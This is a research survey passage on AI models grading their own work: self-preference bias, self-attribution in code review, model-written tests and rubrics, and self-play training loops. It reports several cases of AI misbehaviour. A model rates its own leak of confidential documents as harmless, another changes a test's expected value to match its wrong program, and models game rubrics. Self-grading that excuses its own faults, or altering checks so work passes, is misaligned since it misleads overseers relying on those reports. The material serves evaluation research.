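GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge in that test, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A ratio of 20 means it passed at most 5% of unrelated models' failures, so even a modest number of mistakes about its own programs would produce a large ratio. The programs that GPT-5 gets wrong may also be unusually hard to judge. When the researchers compared only programs of similar difficulty, its ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and zero in the easiest.

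When GPT-5 and four judges from other families decided by majority vote, the ratio for GPT-5's programs fell from 20 to about 4. GPT-5 had only one vote, so at least two other judges must have accepted each failing program that the committee passed. This suggests that part of the original ratio came from mistakes that are hard for any model to spot, and part from GPT-5's own judging. The second part may not be favouritism, since a model that misreads a problem when writing a program may well misread it the same way when judging.

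On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective rubrics, GPT-5 gave itself 4 to 5 points out of 100 more than its general strictness would predict, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11 more. There was no answer key, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five models as the reference. Among items that both models had failed, GPT-5 was still 46% more likely to wrongly pass itself than to wrongly pass Claude Sonnet 4.5. Self-preference was stronger on items about communication and emergency referrals than on items about accuracy.

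Claude Sonnet 4.5 was harsh on its own answers to everyday requests but had a ratio of 1.8 when judging programs. A judge that seems fair on one task may therefore be biased on another.

Having the judge reason before its verdict has mixed effects on self-preference. Chen, Wei and their co-authors found that reasoning made judges less likely to pick their own wrong answers. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their baseline, the effect was inconsistent, and self-preference seemed to rise in Qwen models. On the simple instructions, more reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 84% to 92%, but also raised its self-preference ratio from about 1 to 1.6.

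### Familiar wording

Judges may favour their own answers simply because the wording is familiar. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a model to predict. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because it is made up of words to which the model assigned a high probability.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used conversations in which people had chosen the better of two answers. GPT-4 agreed with them 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's answer.

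To test whether familiarity was responsible, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by how much their perplexities differed, then compared pairs that included the judge's own answer with pairs that didn't. For four of the six models they could test, the judge favoured low-perplexity answers about equally in both kinds of pair, so it didn't seem to matter who had written the answer once the wording was equally familiar. They couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, which had shown the strongest self-preference. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) offers some indirect evidence. It found that GPT-4 favoured summaries with low perplexity, as measured by GPT-3, more than expert raters did.

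More recent results suggest that familiarity is only part of the explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found only a modest correlation (about −0.3 to −0.4) between perplexity and a judge's preferences when the two answers were in different languages. The judge still favoured English answers at the same difference in perplexity. In the rubric experiments, nine judges were about 1.5 times as likely to wrongly pass their own programs as others', even among the programs they found most predictable.

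Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had five models answer questions about long passages and explain their choices. Each model then judged its own answer against another model's. Replacing just two words in the judge's explanation of its own answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognise the answer as its own, and less likely to prefer that answer when it was wrong.

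Mahbub and Feng then had the judge paraphrase the competing answer so that both answers would be in the judge's style. They expected this to reduce self-preference further, but self-preference increased. Without the difference in style, the judge apparently chose the answer it agreed with. Rewording can't fix that, because a judge has to use its beliefs about what is correct.

In loops like the self-rewarding one of 2024, the model compares only its own answers, so a bias toward familiar wording matters more than self-preference. A judge that scores predictable text higher could still favor the most typical answers, as a confidence reward does explicitly.

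### Judging in the same conversation

A coding assistant that has just written a patch (a change to existing code) can check it in the same conversation or in a new one. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models to see whether this affects the model's judgment. In a new conversation, the patch is in the user's message, like any other text to be reviewed. In the same conversation, the patch is in the model's own earlier turn, or the model writes and rates it in a single reply.

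The researchers ran each patch's tests to see whether it worked, then measured how well the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0.5 for one that guesses.

| Where the model rates its own patch | AUROC |
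|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 |
| After its own earlier turn | 0.92 |
| In the reply that contains the patch | 0.89 |

So the judge put roughly 1 in 100 such pairs in the wrong order when it rated the patch in a fresh context, and 11 in 100 when it wrote and rated the patch in one reply. Ratings rose most for the faulty patches, which is why the separation got worse.

Some individual changes were much larger. In a simulation where models could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context and 0 when the leak was its own earlier action. Another test used code with planted comments that told the model to write something insecure. In one setting, a model that had followed those comments was five times as likely to approve the result when the conversation presented it as the model's own work. Nothing rewarded the models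 for approving their own work, so this isn't collusion.

Just telling the judge who wrote a patch had little effect. In a fresh context, average ratings stayed within about half a point out of ten whether the prompt named the judge, another model or nobody as the author. Panickssery and colleagues found a bigger effect from labels. When they swapped the names on two summaries, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reversed their preferences on one of the two sets of articles. Both findings can hold, since a small bias could decide between two similar summaries but barely change the rating of a single patch.

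The leniency mostly disappeared when another model had written the patch and the software inserted it into the judge's earlier turn. The leniency therefore seems to depend both on whether the judge wrote the work and on where the work appears.

This makes the bias easy to miss in testing. A developer who tests a self-reviewing assistant on prewritten patches might measure an AUROC of 0.99 and then get 0.89 in use. Prewritten examples do sometimes reveal the bias. Ratings of risky computer actions, such as responses to phishing emails, shifted even when the judge hadn't produced the actions. Giving one of the models more room to reason didn't consistently reduce the bias. Khullar and colleagues used fairly simple, short tasks, so the size of the effect in a working session lasting hours is unclear.

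### Repeated rounds of writing and judging

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, studied what happens when an author and a judge share a conversation for several rounds. They started with 23 college application essays written by people. GPT-3.5 scored each essay out of 10 using a rubric and gave feedback. The same model, given an author's instructions, then rewrote the essay. They repeated this five times without changing the model's weights. Three people rated each version without seeing the earlier ones.

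The judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. After the rewrites, the judge's scores were far above the human ones, and they stayed high even when the human scores fell in the last round. But when the same model, GPT-3.5, scored the essays one at a time, without the conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones. So it could grade these essays about as people did, but not when it shared a conversation history with the author.

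The researchers also varied how much of that history each role could see. The judge's scores differed from people's scores when the author and judge both saw the last round, and the gap was larger when both saw the last three. The gap was no longer statistically significant when one saw a single round and the other saw three, which is surprising because these unequal arrangements contain more history than the one where both roles see a single round. Pan and colleagues think that a shared context leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. But with only 23 essays in each arrangement, the experiment could easily have missed a smaller gap. GPT-4 inflated its scores less than GPT-3.5 did.

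### A fresh context or a different model

Grading in a fresh context removes self-attribution without requiring a second model. It takes somewhat more compute, because the model has to reread the work instead of reusing stored computation from the first conversation. A fresh context doesn't remove self-preference or the bias toward familiar wording. The judges in the self-preference experiments already saw the answers as ordinary text to compare or grade, so the bias measured there is what remains in a fresh context.

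A different model didn't write the work it is rating, so it has no work of its own to prefer and should show much less self-attribution, even in the original conversation. But it can still favour familiar wording, and it may share the actor's errors.

How closely the judge is related to the model that wrote the work also matters. In the programming test, GPT-5 was about 12 times as likely to pass failing programs by its relative GPT-OSS-120B as those by unrelated models. This was lower than the ratio of 20 for its own programs, but GPT-5 was still far from an independent judge of its relative's work. It is safer to have a model from another family review a coding assistant's patch in a new conversation. If the assistant must review its own work, a new conversation is still worth using, and developers should test how well it judges patches it has just written.

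## Models that write the test and mark it

A model can mark its own answers too generously even when someone else set the questions. When it also writes the questions, they may suit it better than they suit other models, and fair marking would not correct for that. Developers use model-written tests to compare finished models and to supply rewards in training, where the actor adapts to any flaw in the test.

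### Three models examine each other

Good benchmarks are slow and expensive to write by hand, and new models soon get nearly everything right. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied the cheap alternative, in which a model writes the questions and marks the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages: Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that had written the texts marked the translations. (The researchers avoided widely spoken languages because the models translate them almost perfectly, which leaves little to measure.)

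This table shows each translator's average rank, where 1 is best:

| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Every model came first on its own test. Xu and colleagues measure the effect as:

self-bias = rank on its own test − average rank on the other models' tests

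For Gemini this is 1.222 − (1.509 + 1.457) ÷ 2 = −0.261. A negative number means a model ranks itself better than the others rank it.

To separate the two jobs, the researchers also had an unrelated translation-scoring program mark the model-written tests, and had the models mark translations of texts that people had written:

| What the model does | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the test | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
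| Marks a human-written test | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Writes and marks the test | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. For all three models, doing both jobs was indeed worse than only writing the test. But it was clearly worse than only marking for Claude alone, and GPT-4.1 was less biased when it did both. (The marking-only averages seem to cover fewer languages, so small differences between the rows don't mean much.)

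A weakness of the measure is that it treats the other two models' rankings as correct. Suppose three models are equally good and only one of them marks fairly. Its average rank on its own test is 2. The other two always put themselves first, so the fair model's average rank on their tests is 2.5. Its self-bias is therefore −0.5, even though it marked fairly. If all three were fair, every score would be close to zero, so the results show that some bias exists, but not how much of it belongs to each model. Xu and colleagues describe their measure as relative for this reason.

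### Why a model's own questions suit it

Part of the advantage came from the models writing each test text together with its translation, because they seem to have avoided text they couldn't translate. When Gemini wrote Bemba texts without translations, the translation error score rose from 2.7 to 8.5. The change was much smaller for GPT-4.1 and Claude. All three models still favoured themselves on tests made this way, so the advantage also had another cause.

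Xu and colleagues think the bias arises because models fall back on a few habits in languages they know badly. Each model's texts were more like its own texts on other topics than like anything the other models wrote. About 22% of Gemini's texts got stuck repeating the same phrases, as did 6% of GPT-4.1's, and a model translated its own repetitive texts better than the other models did. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because Claude wrote no such texts and still had the largest bias when it both wrote the test and marked it.

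Choosing more varied texts reduced self-bias when the independent scoring program did the marking. The researchers compared each model's 50 most repetitive texts with its 50 most varied. Self-bias shrank from −0.240 to −0.170 for Gemini and from −0.296 to −0.195 for GPT-4.1, and it disappeared for Claude. When the models also did the marking, variety made no significant difference to GPT-4.1's self-bias.

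The bias also shrank when the models wrote in a language they knew well. When they wrote English texts to be translated into Bemba or Aymara, every score was within 0.15 of zero, and some models ranked themselves slightly too low. Gemini showed the same pattern on chatbot requests, with a self-bias close to zero in English and −0.39 in Bemba. But GPT-4.1 scored about −0.2 in English, Korean and Bemba, so unfamiliar languages don't explain its bias.

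Self-made tests seem more trustworthy when the models being compared are clearly weaker than the one that wrote the test. The three frontier models produced the same ranking of three open-weight models, except that GPT-4.1 somewhat favoured a Qwen model. This is of limited help, because people mostly use rankings to choose between close rivals.

Self-bias doesn't always change a ranking. *TraceDance* (2026) describes a benchmark built automatically from records of AI agents in real use, with a panel of models as judges. Removing each model's own judge from the panel left that model's rank unchanged. But the panel was lenient towards all the models. When people marked a sample of the same answers, they passed fewer than half of those the panel had passed.

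### When the judge taught the student

A judge can be biased even if it wrote neither the test questions nor the answers, because it may have helped to train the model being tested. Developers often train small models on a large model's answers, then use the same large model to judge the small models. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Preference Leakage* that judges favour models trained in this way.

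They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small Mistral model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other. For each student in a pair, the researchers calculated:

excess = (win rate with its own teacher as judge − average win rate) ÷ average win rate

A student's excess is how far its win rate with its own teacher judging exceeds its average win rate across both teachers, as a percentage of that average. The leakage score is the mean of the two students' excesses. Suppose two equally good students each win 62% of comparisons when their own teacher judges and 38% when the other teacher does. Each student's average is 50%, so the leakage score is 12 ÷ 50, or 24%. Li and colleagues measured about the same score for GPT-4o and Gemini.

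They then repeated the experiment with judges less closely related to the model that wrote the training data:

| Relation between the judge and the data writer | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data writer had itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The preference persists when passed from one student to another, but it weakens quickly across generations of a model family. It was also near zero for one pair of unrelated teachers, GPT-4o and Llama. This may be because those two judges favor similar answers, since the score detects leakage only when the judges disagree.

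The judges didn't appear to recognise their students' answers, as they did roughly as well as chance or worse when asked to pick them out. A small classifier, however, could tell the three students apart 82% of the time. The students had evidently picked up features of their teachers' writing. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics.

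The teaching method also affects leakage. When the teachers only chose the better of two answers and the student learned from those choices through DPO, the leakage score was 5.2%. A judge seems to pass on much less of its style to a student by grading answers than by writing them. However, most of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers rarely publish enough about their training data for outsiders to tell which judges are related to which models.

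### Tasks that come with a checker

In Absolute Zero, a code executor computed the answer to each task the model set itself. But many useful tasks have no answer to compute. For example, when the task is to exchange a customer's order, a model in self-play has to decide which changes to the shop's database count as success.

Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, made the task setter supply evidence that its checker works. The setter, Llama 3.1 8B, first explores an environment, such as a simulated shop with a customer database. It then writes a bundle with four parts:

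- an instruction, such as a request to return a particular order
- a checking function, which is a short program that decides whether an attempt succeeded
- an example solution, which the function should accept
- three failing cases, which the function should reject

Software runs the checking function on the solution and the failing cases, and discards the task if any result is wrong. Few tasks survive:

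| Requirement | Tasks that pass |
|---|---|
| The checking function runs | 47.7% |
| It also accepts the example solution | 9.5% |
| It also rejects all three failing cases | 5.2% |

One of the researchers then read 50 attempts at tasks from each stage. Requiring a working solution removed many impossible tasks, such as returning an order that didn't exist. But it also increased the number of wrong attempts that earned a reward, because a checker that accepts almost anything will also accept the example solution. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of checkers accept everything and the rest accept their own example solution 15% of the time. The share of tasks with a useless checker would rise from 5% before this filter to about 26% after it. The failing cases filter out these checkers, and after that step the researcher found no wrongly rewarded attempts in the sample. Some good attempts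 still failed because the instruction was incomplete. For example, "Help me return one of my latest orders" doesn't specify which order.

The same Llama model then trained on 800 of its own tasks. Its average success rate on existing benchmarks in four environments rose from 12.0% to 23.5%. An earlier method, in which the model wrote only instructions and judged the attempts itself, reached 12.9%. That method also skipped the exploration, so the comparison doesn't show how much the checker alone contributed. The task setter stayed fixed, so it couldn't learn to game the filters.

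The filters also can't catch a misunderstanding that runs through the whole bundle, because one model writes every part. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) shows how often this can happen when models test their own programs for finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how structures deform. In 71 cases, or 28.5% of the failures analysed, the program and the model's own reference calculations shared an error or an unchecked assumption. For instance, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 misread a material parameter the same way in both its program and its expected results. In another task, it wrote the correct expected value, then replaced it with a calculation that matched its program's wrong output. An independent test would have caught the misreading, but it would have caught the replacement only if the actor couldn't edit the test.

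### How model-written rubrics fail

Open-ended answers usually can't be checked by running a program, so the model writes a rubric instead, and training rewards whatever meets it.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives simple examples of two common faults in rubrics, omissions and vague criteria. One rubric, for a question about the capital of France, checked only that the answer named Paris, so an answer that put Paris in Asia got full marks. Another asked for a definition of convergence without saying what a correct definition must contain, so an answer with a wrong definition passed.

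#### Demands that no honest answer can meet

A rubric can also require something that the evidence doesn't allow. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collects 169 tasks in which the question calls for a conclusion that the supplied documents can't support. One task calls for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, to one decimal place and without hedging, but the documents report no trials of prevention.

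A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave 30 of its 100 points for stating such a number without hedging. It also gave full marks on prevention for the answer "0.0%", on the grounds that there were no trials. An answer asserting 0.0% scored 100, while an honest answer explaining that the documents gave no such probability scored 36.

Qin and colleagues tested 11 models as rubric writers, with the same procedure each time:

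1. The model reads the question and the documents and writes a rubric.
2. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as highly as possible.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 marks this answer and an honest one against the rubric.
4. Claude Opus 5 checks the attacker's answer against a list of what the documents do and don't support. The rubric writer never sees this list.

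The rubric fails if the attacker's answer makes an unsupported claim and still scores at least as well as the honest one. On 150 tasks, failure rates ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4 mini. On 45 tasks chosen because at least two of three reference models had already failed them, the rates ranged from 36% to 98%. Rubrics written to match the list of supported claims never failed on those 45 tasks, so a good rubric was possible.

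Telling the models to reward faithful use of the evidence helped only somewhat. It reduced failures on the hard tasks from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Claude Sonnet 5 was statistically significant, and that was before correcting for the three comparisons.

The failure rates depend heavily on which model does the final check. Qin and colleagues kept Opus 5's rubrics for the 45 hard tasks and GPT-5.5's attacks the same, and changed only the checker. Opus 5, checking its own rubrics, found that 33% had failed, while Gemini 3.8 Flash found 67% and GPT-5.6 Sol found 76%. Opus 5 may have missed unsupported claims that its rubrics also missed, or the other two may have been too strict. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, but the gap makes Opus 5's first place among the rubric writers less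 convincing.

#### Attacking a rubric before using it

Yang, Zhang and their co-authors use attacks to repair rubrics before training starts. In their RubricArmor system, an attacker writes a bad answer that meets every criterion. A quality judge confirms that the answer has a serious defect, and a repair agent changes the rubric to catch it. The system keeps the change only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer agrees that the other criteria are intact. This repeats for up to seven rounds.

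The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Rubrics written directly by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the better answer the higher score 70.1% of the time, and the repaired rubrics did so 77.1% of the time. Gemini also acted as the attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, so the improvement did not depend on a second model finding the faults. When Gemini described possible weaknesses in its rubric without writing an answer that exploited them, accuracy reached only 71.7%. A model can apparently find many of the weaknesses in its own rubric, but it does much better when it has to write an answer that exploits one.

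The repaired rubrics also worked better as rewards than rubrics from other rubric-writing methods, giving three small Qwen models the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. The repairs finish before training begins, so the actor can't influence them. Shan and Shao (2026) warn in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that updating the rubric and the actor together can create feedback loops. RubricArmor still relies on a model, the quality judge, to decide what counts as a defect, so the judge's mistakes can end up in the rubric.

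#### The trouble with adding up points

Even sensible criteria can produce a bad reward. Most systems add up the points for each criterion, so an answer can make up for missing the main point by covering several minor ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) illustrates this with medical advice, where reminding someone to drink water could earn as many points as correctly judging how urgently they need care.

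After training on such rubrics, a small Qwen model's score for covering the rubric's points rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on doctors' separate criteria for whether the answer suited the patient fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" was almost 11,000 characters long and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

Mahmoud and colleagues had blamed a similar result on what their rubrics left out. Here the wording of the criteria was not the main problem. Putting the same criteria into groups, and giving points for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, recovered about a third of the loss. Making the answers 42% shorter recovered almost none. The full method also cancels a group's points if the answer makes a specified serious mistake, such as delaying urgent care. It raised the score on the doctors' criteria to 36.8, still well below the untrained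 model's.

### Claude as examiner of Claude

AI laboratories also use models to test whether their new models behave safely. Anthropic has used a tool called Petri to help assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. A researcher describes a situation, and an auditor model acts it out with the model under test, playing the user and simulating any software tools. A judge model then scores the conversation for behaviour such as deception or helping with harmful requests.

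If Claude were the only auditor and judge, it might write scenarios that Claude handles well or grade Claude leniently. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) therefore used models from several developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 each ran 181 scenarios on every model tested, and Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 each scored all the resulting conversations. Petri also passes the most worrying conversations to people, according to Anthropic's announcement of the first version. This helps to catch false alarms, but it won't catch bad behaviour that every judge missed.

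Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 got the best overall results. Opus 4.5 was also one of the judges, and GPT-5.2 is closely related to another. They may well have deserved their scores, since newer models generally did better. Averaging over three judges reduces the effect of one judge's favouritism by two-thirds. Comparing the judges' separate scores would check for favouritism more directly.

Models often recognise that they are being tested and may then behave better than usual. Petri 2.0 added a classifier that checks the auditor's messages before they are sent and returns any that look unrealistic for rewriting. Together with more realistic scenarios, this led to a median drop of 47% in how often Claude models showed signs of recognising a test. The changes also made opportunities to misbehave less obvious, so some models missed them and looked more restrained.

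Anthropic's other tool, Bloom, measures how often a model shows a particular behaviour, such as resisting being shut down. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 16 models, including Claude models. Claude Opus 4.1 carried out every stage, interpreting the description of the behaviour, inventing the scenarios, running the conversations and scoring them.

The researchers checked this arrangement in two ways. First, they scored 40 conversations by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judges. Opus 4.1 agreed with them most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.86, but Claude models probably had an advantage because the researchers had improved the judge's instructions by fixing mistakes that Claude models made. Second, they told Claude models to behave in ten odd ways, such as flattering users, and hid those instructions from the judge. Bloom distinguished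 nine of the ten from normal Claude. The exception was self-promotion, which normal Claude did about as often as the model told to do it.

These checks show that Claude can detect bad behaviour in Claude, but not that it treats Claude and other developers' models alike. Testing that would take something like the comparison by Xu and colleagues, with models from several developers each writing and marking a full set of scenarios. The choice of examiner also affects the results. When Gupta and colleagues changed only the model that ran the conversations, the difference in scores between normal Claude and a version told to become steadily more enthusiastic was about 1 point out of 10 with GPT-5 and about 6 with other models. They also advise against using Bloom to check whether code works or a mathematical answer is right, because the judge may not be able to tell.

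Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic gave control of Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit, in May 2026. Anthropic said this would help people see the results as neutral. Meridian Labs can change the software without a laboratory's approval, but that doesn't make any particular test independent. In the current version, *Inspect Petri*, the person running an audit chooses the auditor, the model under test and the judge separately. The example in its documentation uses one Claude model as the auditor and another as the judge of an OpenAI model.

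## Training loops in which one model fills all three roles

In some training loops, a model or copies of it write the questions, answer them, and decide which answers count as correct. A flawed test written by a model can distort a ranking of finished models, but in a training loop it also changes the model that writes the next test. Several of these loops have raised benchmark scores without any human-written questions or answers. The gains mostly come early, and in a ten-round run of R-Zero, the model finished well below its starting score.

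### The loop without an answer key

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, started with two copies of one base model, a task setter and an actor. One round goes like this:

1. The setter trains for five steps while the actor stays fixed. It writes mathematics questions, and the actor answers each one ten times. The setter earns the most when half of the answers match the most common one.
2. The updated setter writes 8,000 new questions, and the actor again answers each one ten times.
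3. The software treats the most common answer as correct. It keeps a question only if between three and seven of the ten answers match that one.
4. The actor trains on these questions for 15 steps, earning 1 for an answer that matches the stored majority and 0 for any other.

The setter's reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, as before, but p is the share of the actor's answers that agree, whereas Absolute Zero uses the share that a code executor finds correct. A question therefore looks easy if the actor always gives the same wrong answer, and a question with no answer looks suitably hard if the attempts split about evenly.

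Suppose the actor answers a question 16 times. Twelve answers agree on the same wrong number, and the other four are correct. One kind of self-consistency reward pays each answer the share of the group that agrees with it, so each wrong answer earns 12/16, or 0.75, and each correct one earns 4/16, or 0.25. The average is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.217, which gives these GRPO advantages:

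wrong answers: (0.75 − 0.625) ÷ 0.217 = +0.58

correct answers: (0.25 − 0.625) ÷ 0.217 = −1.73

Training makes the wrong answer more likely and pushes each correct attempt down three times as hard as it pushes each wrong one up. With an answer key, the advantages would be +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. R-Zero's all-or-nothing scoring gives the same advantages as the sharing version here, because GRPO rescales the scores and there are only two different answers. The setter's reward doesn't reflect the mistake either, because when three quarters of the answers agree, it is 0.5 whichever answer is right.

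*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) merges the roles further. It uses one set of weights to write and answer the questions, and the only input is a short prompt that names a topic, such as algebra word problems. The actor answers each question four times, and the majority answer serves as the key. The setter earns a reward of 1 if some but not all of the answers agree, and 0 if all four are the same or all four are different.

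In one sample, the setter asked for 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The actor worked out the division as about 3.69, dropped everything after the decimal point, and answered 235. The correct answer is about 235.7. If most of the four attempts gave 235, training would have reinforced the mistake.

For programming problems, the setter writes five unit tests instead of relying on a vote. The actor's reward is the fraction of tests its program passes, and the setter's reward is 1 if the program passes some but not all of them. If one of the five tests is wrong, a correct program passes only the other four, so the setter gets the full reward because of its own mistake.

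### What the loops gained

Three rounds of R-Zero raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to 49.9. Its average on three general reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.3 to 31.2, although all the training questions were mathematical. An 8-billion-parameter version gained about 5 points in mathematics.

Two later papers reran R-Zero on the same 4-billion-parameter model and seven benchmarks, and found smaller gains. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, measured a best score of 49.1, up from 46.2. Deng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, measured a rise from 43.6 to 45.9. The untrained model's score differs across the three papers, presumably because the researchers prompted it and graded its answers differently. A gain of 2 or 3 points is probably a safer estimate than 7.

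Chen and colleagues' results come with two useful comparisons. In one, the actor earned its reward just for putting the answer in the right format. In the other, the setter never trained:

| Test | Before training | Self-play | Reward for format only | Setter never trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit multiplication | 79.1% | 94.8% | 82.6% | 93.4% |
| Linear equations | 44.0% | 60.0% | 55.3% | 56.3% |
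| Programming contest problems | 32.0% | 39.1% | not tested | 34.3% |

The format reward alone produced 11 of the 16 points gained on linear equations, but less than 4 of the 16 gained on multiplication. The multiplication result is therefore better evidence that voting improved the model's reasoning. Both gains use the best test scores from any point in 100 training steps, so they wouldn't show a later decline.

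It isn't clear how much training the setter helps. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the actor scored 45.0 with an untrained setter, about 5 points less than with a trained one. In Deng and colleagues' rerun, the actor scored 45.7 with questions from an untrained setter and 45.9 with R-Zero. They reached 47.6 by having a frozen model rewrite its questions and usually keeping a rewrite that made the actor's answers agree less. This took 52% to 61% less time than R-Zero, depending on the model.

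If the setter's training matters so little, much of the early gain is probably the same sharpening that majority voting produces on human-written questions. Deng and colleagues prove a similar result for an idealised version of their loop, in which the model's guaranteed accuracy can't exceed the accuracy of its original majority votes.

### Requests without a definite answer

Voting works only when answers can match, so it can't grade advice or an essay. *J-Zero* handles such tasks by training a judge alongside the task setter and actor. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.2 3B the roles of task setter and actor, but left most of the grading to a separate reward model. In their first version, the setter's reward was the negative of the actor's average score, so the setter learned to write requests that the actor handled badly.

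Some of these runs degenerated into nonsense. With one reward model, the actor learned to answer most requests in Python, even when this clearly didn't help.

Kuba and colleagues then added a second score to both roles' rewards. A frozen copy of the starting model marked each exchange on seven yes-or-no criteria. Two of these concern the request itself, which gives the setter an incentive to write clearly. None of the seven covers whether the response is true. After 1,000 rounds of training, the setter produced a request for instructions to build a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only the air in a 12-litre scuba tank. The actor's response included a warning that this might be impossible, followed by a design that assumed the pressure at that depth is about 1,000 times the pressure at sea level, when it is actually about 11 times.

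GPT-4o compared the trained model's responses with those of the untrained one. Ties counted separately, and the researchers put the untrained model's win rate against itself at one third. The self-play model won 40.6% of comparisons, and a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on existing instructions won 40.9%. Running self-play after the ordinary training raised the win rate from 40.9% to 43.1%, but doing so without the second score lowered it to 40.0%. The largest gains were on open-ended conversational requests, which resemble the ones the setter wrote. On a set of typical chatbot queries, the extra self-play made the model's responses somewhat worse.

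Self-play therefore did about as well here as training on existing instructions. But the main grader was a model that other researchers had trained on preference data, so this is weak evidence about how well a model could do if it trained only on its own grades.

### How R-Zero declines

R-Zero's improvement doesn't last. The smallest model Huang and colleagues tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round. The 4-billion-parameter model improved for three rounds and dropped sharply in the fourth. When a single set of weights filled both roles, it declined after the first round.

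The majority answer, which serves as the answer key, becomes less accurate as the questions get harder. Using GPT-4o's answers as the reference, Huang and colleagues found that it was right for 79% of the questions in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. This loss of accuracy can't fully explain why the models' performance declines, however. In a separate check using Gemini, the 0.6-billion-parameter model started to decline when 71% of its majority answers were still right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 49%.

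Yu and colleagues suggest two other causes: the model reinforces its own biases, and its questions become less varied because they drift towards what it has already learned. Li and colleagues examined the questions and found that many had no right answer.

### Questions with no right answer

Li and colleagues took 200 questions from each of R-Zero's first five rounds and had GPT-5.6 Sol judge whether each was valid. The share it judged valid fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Among the fifth-round questions that passed the agreement filter, which were the ones the actor trained on, the share was about 28%.

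In a larger collection of 1,317 invalid questions, 29% contained a contradiction, 27.5% had no solution, 24% were ambiguous and 14% left out necessary information.

An example shows why the filter favours such questions. Suppose the setter asks for the area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 20. The area could be any positive number up to 25. Five of the actor's ten answers assume the rectangle is a square and give 25, while the others give 24, 21 or 16. Agreement is 50%, so the setter earns the highest reward, the question passes the filter, and training treats 25 as the correct answer. If the setter adds that one side has length 4, nine of the ten answers may be 24, and the filter then rejects the question as too easy.

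The fifth-round figures imply that an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely as a valid one to pass the filter. Huang and colleagues described the filter as a form of quality control, because very low agreement often means that a question is ambiguous or badly posed. That may be true of the questions it removes for low agreement, but it also removes questions with high agreement, which are probably valid more often than the rest. The filter still seems worth having. When Huang and colleagues switched it off, the mathematics average fell from 49.1 to 47.4 and the general average from 31.2 to 26.7. The filter selects questions that give the actor something to learn, but the actor's answers can disagree because a question is hard or because its meaning is unclear, and the filter can't distinguish these cases.

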